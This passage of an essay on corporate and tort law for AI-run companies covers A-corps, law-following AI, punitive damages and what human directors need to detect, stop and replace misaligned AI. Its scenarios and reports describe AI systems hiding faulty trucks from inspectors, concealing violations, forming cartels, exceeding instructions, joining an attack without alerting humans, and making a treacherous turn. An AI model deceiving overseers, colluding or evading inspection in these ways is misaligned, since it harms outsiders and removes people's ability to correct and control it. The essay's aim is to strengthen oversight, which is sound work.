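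Another difficulty is that the A-corp's money belongs to its human owner. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who does not share the AI's goal might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They reply that if the A-corp were doing well, the owner might prefer to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own purposes.

Such a salary would give the AI very little to lose. Suppose an A-corp earns $1 million a year and the owner lets the AI use 2 percent of it, or $20,000, for its own goal. A court then fines the A-corp $500,000. If they share the loss in the same proportion, the AI loses $10,000 and the owner loses $490,000. The AI is in the same position as Jensen and Meckling's executive with a tiny shareholding. A larger share would make the fine matter more to the AI and so could protect outsiders better, but it would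 also increase what the AI's separate goal costs the owner.

This difficulty disappears if the AI and its owner have the same goal, because the whole fine then sets back that goal. An A-corp that pursued only profit would stay out of a cartel if the expected fine was larger than the gain. If the cartel would bring in $100,000 and the authorities caught one cartel in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1 million. A-corps are therefore better suited to deterring overreach, in which a system pursues its owner's goal by forbidden means, than to dealing with misaligned goals. Overreach is also much better documented, so this is a significant point in favour of A-corps.

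Lawsuits can also take years, and an agent whose only goal is to finish a task by Friday loses nothing if a court takes the A-corp's money next year. The agent's manager would have to restrain it, which requires the manager to have longer-term goals and to notice what the agent is doing.

Arbel and colleagues offer sceptics an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. The simulation is some evidence that models can take penalties into account, but weak evidence of how a system with a hidden goal would behave at work. Selection doesn't guarantee compliance either, because it favours A-corps that keep their resources, which they can do by hiding their violations as well as by obeying the law.

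### Treacherous turns

AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue a harmful goal openly. A-corps might make this happen sooner by giving AI systems a legal way to accumulate money.

Arbel and colleagues reply that a system with such a goal would look for resources anyway. If it acquires them through an A-corp, the authorities can see them and confiscate them. Having a lawful route to wealth also makes breaking the law less attractive. They expect many A-corps to benefit from trade and to help defend the legal order that makes it possible, so if one A-corp turned hostile, the others could resist it. A-corps would also have to develop tools to monitor their own subordinates, and people could use those tools to monitor A-corps.

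Confiscation is most useful against a system that is still weak. A treacherous system waits until the courts can no longer stop it, and by then the threat of confiscation doesn't deter it. A lawful income gives the system less reason to defy the courts, but it also pays for the resources it would need to do so successfully. Which effect is stronger would depend on how much wealth the authorities let an A-corp build up before intervening.

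The argument about mutual defence assumes that the other A-corps have different goals. A thousand A-corps on one model might share the same misaligned goal, just as a thousand taxi companies might share the same fault. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, most of the agents in contact with the group joined in, which is not encouraging. But they had no property at stake, so the case does not show whether owning something would have made them defend the rules.

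Arbel and colleagues do not claim that A-corps can solve the whole problem. Their argument is strongest for systems that would gain from many years of lawful trade and weakest for a system that could achieve its goals with a single success.

### AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment

A second worry is that successful A-corps would end up controlling much of the economy. Humanity could lose its influence gradually, without any single system turning against it.

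Arbel and colleagues argue that if AI does a large part of the economy's work and there are no A-corps, the profits may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. A government could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, for example with people who had lost their jobs. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries, limit their size according to their record, or require developers to train models in different ways so that the models don't all have the same goals.

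These answers deal with inequality better than with the loss of power. Taxing and regulating A-corps requires a government that can still act against their wishes, and the objection is that governments might gradually lose that ability. LoPucki had already noted that American companies are allowed to spend money on elections. An A-corp's human owner could in principle restrain it, but an owner who depends on the income and does not understand the business may seldom try.

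When A-corps have human owners, the outcome also depends on who those owners are. If a few developers own most of the A-corps, the profits will go to the same few companies as before unless the government redistributes them.

### A duty to build AI that obeys the law

An A-corp obeys the law because breaking it is expensive. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of agent an "AI henchman". It is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests and it expects to get away with it. Such an agent would avoid most crimes because they could cost its principal money, but it would commit one that nobody was likely to detect.

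O'Keefe and colleagues would instead have the law require developers to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders. The agents would be "legal actors", with duties but no rights. They argue that this makes sense once a machine can read the law and adjust its conduct. People blame a stabbing on the stabber and not the knife. But if the knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

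Giving AI agents legal duties would fill a gap in ordinary liability law. An employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, and software that owes no duties cannot breach them. Armour and Eidenmüller's rule has a similar gap because it doesn't specify when an algorithm's act is unlawful. If AI agents had duties, a court could decide whether an agent had breached one and, if so, make the company pay. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, connects it to agency law's traditional assumption that agents must obey the law whatever their principals want. Without that obligation, principals could profit by having their agents harm other people.

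Many legal duties depend on a person's state of mind, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) identifies as a difficulty for applying existing law to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention can be understood largely as a disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what frustrates it, and that software can have such a disposition. If that fails to persuade, they would choose whichever rule best protected the public. *Legal Alignment* also raises the problem that laws written for people may permit conduct that becomes harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For instance, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation.

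O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that AI agents obey every law perfectly. They are most confident that the duty to follow the law should apply to agents that do government work, where officials are often immune from lawsuits. They are unsure when it should apply elsewhere, so extending it to every delivery company would go beyond their argument. They would use fines and lawsuits in many settings, but in the most dangerous ones, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it followed the law.

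Prior approval and compulsory insurance have different effects when nobody knows whether retraining has removed a dangerous goal. An insured taxi company keeps its old software and pays $100,000 a year. Under prior approval, it could not operate until it had evidence. This protects outsiders better but keeps useful systems off the road. The approving authority would also face the same difficulty as the insurer, because a system with a hidden goal might pass the authority's tests.

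O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that agents will not follow the law by default and that making them do so is a form of AI alignment. Their proposal therefore depends on whether developers can give a system the disposition they intend. Some models have formed cartels while apparently aware of the rules, which suggests that understanding the law is not enough to make a system follow it.

The proposal could still work alongside A-corps. Systems would be trained to obey the law, and confiscation would be a second defence. Arbel and Salib, who helped devise A-corps, also contributed to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

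### Punitive damages for harm too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would hold the people who make AI liable. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims, so ordinary damages cannot make developers take account of them. Weil would have courts make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases, which are added to compensation for the victim's actual loss.

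Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets releases a model. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that it causes a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance that the same fault causes a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1.1 million a year, of which $1 million comes from the catastrophe. But the developer can lose no more than $2 billion, so the catastrophe adds only $20,000 a year to its expected costs. Its total expected cost is $120,000 a year, so it would refuse to pay $500,000 a year for a precaution that removed both risks.

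A court would make up the missing $980,000 a year by awarding an extra $98 million in punitive damages for any $10 million accident. The developer's expected costs would rise to $1.1 million, so it would take the precaution.

Weil's approach has an advantage over making the taxi company pay, because the developer can usually do more to change the model. But his approach also depends on the developer's wealth. A taxi subsidiary with $2 million loses the same $2 million whether the bill is $10 million or $108 million. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, the framework now combines strict liability with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then face the risk of many companies failing at once.

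American law would have to change first. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's essay on the proposal, identifies two obstacles: current law generally requires victims to prove negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $9.8 million rather than $98 million, and a judge would have no claims record to help choose between the two figures.

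Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should have a smaller role, mainly filling gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central policy problem directly. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, which would require government approval before AI is put to its most dangerous uses.

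The greatest difficulty for Weil is that a developer might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this, and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. Under this rule, a court would add a large sum if retraining that halves the number of taxi accidents also halves the chance of a catastrophe, and nothing if the retraining doesn't affect that chance.

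That condition keeps developers from spending money on the wrong precaution, but without an accident there is still no case. Although the delivery company's maintenance system had a misaligned goal from the start, a court would have had nothing to punish until the system controlled its own inspections.

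## What human directors would still be for

If a company still has a human director who is able to act, she could take a dangerous system off the road before it causes an accident for which a court can make the company pay. Whether the law requires a company to have a human director depends on where it registers.

### Who may sit on a board

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every member of a corporation's board to be a natural person, meaning a human being. But the same section lets the certificate of incorporation, the corporation's founding document, give the board's powers to another "person or persons". Armour and Eidenmüller note that, on one reading, a corporation can therefore do without a board.

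The law treats a company as a person but not a computer program, so software cannot directly take the board's place. *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation* (Petrin, 2024) describes LoPucki's way around this. A founder sets up two corporations without shareholders, puts the same algorithm in control of each, and has them agree to manage one another. A legal person then fills every formal role, and no human is involved. This is one scholar's reading of the statute, and a judge might decide that two empty companies cannot provide each other with management.

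Armour and Eidenmüller find nothing in Cayman Islands company law that requires any director to be human. Bainbridge explains in a post for Oxford Law Blogs that Britain let companies serve as directors without restriction until 2006. The *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director, though the others may be companies. Parliament approved a stricter rule in 2015 requiring every director to be human, but the 2006 rule is still on the statute book.

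British law requires a company to have at least one human director, but that director may have no influence. If two companies run by software hold the other seats on a three-member board that decides by majority, they can outvote the human every time.

### Bayern's company without people

Shawn Bayern's route to a company controlled by software uses a limited liability company, or LLC, instead of a corporation with a board. An LLC is an American business form whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern, Burri and colleagues explain the steps in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). One person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. She transfers to the company any equipment the program needs, then withdraws as its only member. The company then has no members,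 but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

They suggest that the founder of an online archive might want this if she did not trust future managers to preserve the collection. They take no position on whether such companies would be good for society.

The route may not work everywhere, even in the United States. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that state LLC statutes often do not permit or foresee a company without members. New York's statute allows a company to go 180 days without members, or another period if the operating agreement sets one. A founder who wanted the company to last forever without members would have to persuade a court that "another period" can be unlimited.

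Scholars in Germany have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH, or limited liability company, can exist without members. A GmbH can lose its last member by accident, for instance if the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Max Hachenburg thought the company could then continue indefinitely, but most scholars now accept a memberless GmbH only as a stage on the way to dissolution. Critics of permanently memberless companies say that founders could use them to evade the law on foundations, and that nobody would be able to make the company's decisions. Bayern and colleagues think the second criticism is much weaker once software can decide. But a separate German rule requires managing directors to be human, so software still could not fill that role.

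There is also the practical objection that once the last member has left, nobody has clear authority to change the agreement if the program goes wrong, but outsiders can still exploit its faults. Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom* cites The DAO, an investment fund that ran on computer code. A hacker drained a third of its money in 2016.

### Vital and SKAI

The best-known story about a machine on a board concerns Vital, an algorithm at the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures. Möslein confirms that Vital was only an observer, although the media reported in 2014 that it could vote on investments like the other directors. It analysed data on life sciences companies and helped the firm approve two investments. Someone who worked with the firm said it was not yet what people would call AI.

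Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as an independent member with a vote. The fund's public list, *Board of Directors*, includes SKAI and at least six people.

Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that under Kazakh law a director "may only be a natural person". Samruk-Kazyna, the fund, has replied that a special statute lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that the statute determines who chooses the directors but does not create a separate test of who can be one.

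Ospanov also asks how SKAI would vote by post. People have to upload its documents, arrange its part in meetings and perhaps sign its ballots, and a court might treat this as unlawful delegation of a director's work. Ospanov therefore advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court overturns a decision in which SKAI took part. Enriques and Zetzsche's objection applies again here, because whoever chooses SKAI's documents can influence its vote without being a director.

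### The argument over the human requirement

The traditional reasons for requiring human directors are transparency and accountability, since outsiders can then see who runs a company and whom to blame. Armour and Eidenmüller call this case weak. They think it conflicts with the common rule that a company may be the general partner, and so the manager, of some partnerships. They also rely on work by Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, who want to let companies hire a service firm as their board. Bainbridge argues that limiting boards to humans rules out a valuable experiment.

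A good argument for allowing service firms on boards does not by itself justify allowing software. A service firm would still do the work through employees, who could notice a fraud and might lose their jobs for ignoring it. Hiring a firm therefore changes which people oversee the company, while AI directors could leave no people overseeing it.

Daeenabi goes further in a 2025 note for the *Hastings Law Journal* and argues that American companies should be allowed to appoint AI directors alongside human and corporate ones. He contrasts the present requirement with the freedom of contract that American businesses usually have. The argument is reasonable for shareholders, who can refuse to invest in a company with AI directors, but weaker for the cyclist, who has no contract with the company.

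*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* makes a case for giving AI legal personhood so that it could serve as a manager. The article describes this as desirable only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool.

Petrin mostly predicts what will happen and leaves open whether it should. He distinguishes administrative tasks, such as scheduling and reporting, from work that requires judgment. Using two surveys of how directors and managers spend their time, he estimates that AI can or soon will be able to do more than half of managers' work but only about a fifth of the board's. He leans towards thinking that AI will eventually master judgment too.

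Today a board of several people oversees a separate group of managers. In *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Petrin expects software to replace the whole board once it can match the benefits of group discussion. If the software has no conflicts of interest, the company will no longer need a separate body to watch for disloyalty, so a single system can do both jobs, which Petrin calls "fused management". Shareholders might still choose the system and could switch to a different one. Petrin considers the requirement that directors be human largely incompatible with this future and presumes that lawmakers will eventually remove it.

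Fused management, in which one system both runs the company and oversees how it is run, makes sense only if that system is loyal. If its goal were misaligned, it would be checking its own work.

Recent writers on directors' duties want people to remain responsible. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the decision to use AI as the board's, and describes the old duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible enough to cover it. But the article concedes that this duty is rarely enforced. *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) expresses less confidence in the existing duties. It argues that when nobody can see how a system reached a decision, shareholders and others cannot tell whether the directors acted responsibly.

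In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that because AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, a company should foresee harm of that kind even if it could not predict exactly what an agent would do. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow people to revoke it.

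### If AI does as it is told

If AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people set, the directors' main job is to choose those goals and answer for them. In the earlier taxi example, better brakes cost $5,000 and removed a 1 in 100 chance of a $2 million accident. If the directors set the algorithm to count such an accident as a $2 million loss, it will fit the brakes, because they prevent $20,000 of expected harm. If they enter $400,000, the algorithm will calculate the expected harm as $4,000, which is less than the brakes cost, and will not fit them.

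The cyclist's lawyer could ask to see that figure. A human manager who gives cyclists' safety little weight seldom writes that down. Written goals could therefore make directors easier to hold to account, as long as the law requires companies to record who approved those goals.

The job would take much less time than it does today. One person working 2,000 hours a year could sit on the boards of all 100 taxi subsidiaries and spend 20 hours on each. That might be enough if every car had the same goal and followed it. She would still have to look for harm that the goal didn't cover, but she could rely on the system's reports because it would have no reason to falsify them.

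Armour and Eidenmüller think that requiring human directors would become a way of regulating firms, and their view fits this situation well. But the regulation would achieve little if the director only signed what others had decided. In a self-driving subsidiary, the parent company's executives would probably choose the goal. They could hire someone with few assets to approve it and take the blame. Whoever sets the goal, including people at the parent, should therefore have the duty to answer for it.

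If the company also had enough insurance to pay its victims, lawmakers would lose fairly little by letting it operate without human directors. Petrin expects the law to move in that direction, with companies themselves bearing more of the responsibility.

### If AI has other goals

The case for human directors is much stronger if the system running the company might acquire a goal that nobody set. The directors would then have to act as a safeguard inside the firm, so they would need to be able to detect that the system is pursuing such a goal, stop it, and run the business without it.

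#### Detecting the problem

Suppose the delivery company has 1,000 trucks, and its maintenance system has kept 50 with worn brakes away from the inspectors. If the system chooses which trucks to inspect, the directors could order 600 inspections and find nothing. If someone else picks 60 trucks at random, they have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of the 50.

One truck with worn brakes could result from an ordinary mistake. The directors should worry more if every truck the system chose for inspection has passed, while about 5 percent of the trucks picked at random have failed. They can make that comparison only if they have a source of information the system does not control.

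Directors also need people to tell them about problems. In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive has less reason to do this if she can consult AI. Directors also cannot count on one AI agent to report another, since investigators found no agent that had alerted a human during the Hugging Face attack.

Some directors may not know which systems they are supposed to oversee. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without approval and that directors are often unaware of it, but they give no figures.

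#### Stopping the system

A board can have the legal right to stop using a system but no practical way to do it. Companies usually rent AI from a supplier, and Petrin notes that they then have little or no control over the AI's algorithms. The delivery company could cancel its subscription, but that might not stop the payments its purchasing system had already scheduled or revoke the passwords the system had given to other agents.

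To be sure of stopping the system, people have to control something it needs and cannot replace. For example, the company's bank could agree to freeze all automated payments when a director calls, and to resume them only after two directors appear in person. The system could not get around the freeze by changing the company's own software.

The directors must also be able to act quickly. If the board needs a week's notice to meet, a purchasing system that makes 20,000 decisions a day will make another 140,000 before the directors can vote. Someone needs the authority to switch it off immediately and explain why to the board later.

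#### Running the firm without it

Even a board that can switch off a system may be unable to afford to do so. In the earlier example, the delivery company would lose $400,000 for each day without its dispatch system. If the system diverts $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, and a replacement takes 30 days to install, switching it off would cost $12 million, more than the system would divert in six years.

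Now suppose the company has kept a second system that can take over in three days, and enough human dispatchers to limit the loss to $100,000 a day in the meantime. Stopping the first system would cost $300,000, and the company would recover that in two months.

But the company has to pay for this backup before it knows whether it will need it. Suppose the second system and the dispatchers cost $600,000 a year, and there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that the main system starts diverting money. In such a year, the company would lose $1.8 million without the backup and $300,000 with it. The backup therefore saves an average of $150,000 a year, a quarter of what it costs. Armour and Eidenmüller expect competition to remove human managers, and the same competition would remove the spare dispatchers.

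The backup would become well worth $600,000 if the same fault also caused $10 million of harm to outsiders, because it would then prevent another $1 million of harm a year on average. But the owners would take that harm into account only if they had to pay for it. Strict liability and insurance could therefore give a company a reason to keep people who know how to run it, even if nobody can tell which goal its AI has learned.

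### A lawful board with no control

Imagine that the delivery company has five honest, experienced human directors. They meet every month and read reports from the AI workforce on costs, safety and legal compliance. The software runs on the supplier's computers, and the company has no separate way to freeze its payments. The last human dispatcher retired three years ago.

This board would satisfy Delaware's requirement that directors be human. It would probably also satisfy the duty of oversight, since the company has a reporting system and its reports contain no warnings. But if the AI workforce concealed a misaligned goal, the directors could not detect the goal, could not be sure of stopping the workforce, and could not deliver parcels without it.

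Delaware courts let directors delegate a company's operations but not give up their authority over it. These directors may have given up that authority without deciding to. Each step, such as letting the software write the safety report or not replacing a dispatcher, could have been a sensible way to save money.

Samruk-Kazyna may have the opposite problem. If Ospanov is right, SKAI's seat on its board conflicts with Kazakh law, but people still outnumber SKAI there and could presumably run the fund if they switched it off. The number of humans on a board is therefore a poor guide to whether humans control the company.

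### What a rule would have to demand

A law meant to keep people in control would have to require the three powers as well as a human name on the register. The board would need its own staff or an outside auditor to choose what to inspect, and would have to get bank statements and accident reports directly from the banks and the police. Named people would have to be able to stop each important system. The company would also have to practise working without each one, perhaps by running one depot by hand for a day every three months.

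Insurers could help enforce such a rule. They may be unable to tell whether retraining has removed a misaligned goal, but they can see whether a depot delivered its parcels while the system was off. The exercise doesn't reveal the system's goals, but a company that can manage without its AI is safer whatever those goals are. The shutdown would need to last long enough to expose real dependence, because a depot might cope for a day by postponing work it could not put off for a month.

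Blycha and colleagues would build some of the controls into the technology. They propose registering every AI system to an identified legal person and checking its actions against legal limits as it works. These controls could make a system easier to stop, but they would not teach anyone to run the business without it. Blycha and colleagues also list testing the proposal as an open question.

The law might limit how many boards one person can sit on. Twenty hours a year may be enough to approve a taxi company's goal, but it is very little time to discover that the software is hiding something. Because companies can register where the law is laxest, a country could impose these duties on any company that operates within its borders.

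The requirements should also depend on what happens when the system stops. A company with one taxi needs little more than a way to make the car pull over safely, because passengers can take another taxi. A firm that distributes medicines to hospitals would need enough trained people to keep deliveries going for weeks.

Directors with all three powers might still hesitate to use them. The cost of switching off a system is immediate and certain, while the evidence against it may be a few failed brake inspections. A board could make the decision easier by agreeing in advance on what would trigger it. For example, it could resolve to suspend the maintenance system whenever trucks picked at random failed inspection twice as often as those the system had chosen, and to keep it off until someone outside the AI workforce had found out why.
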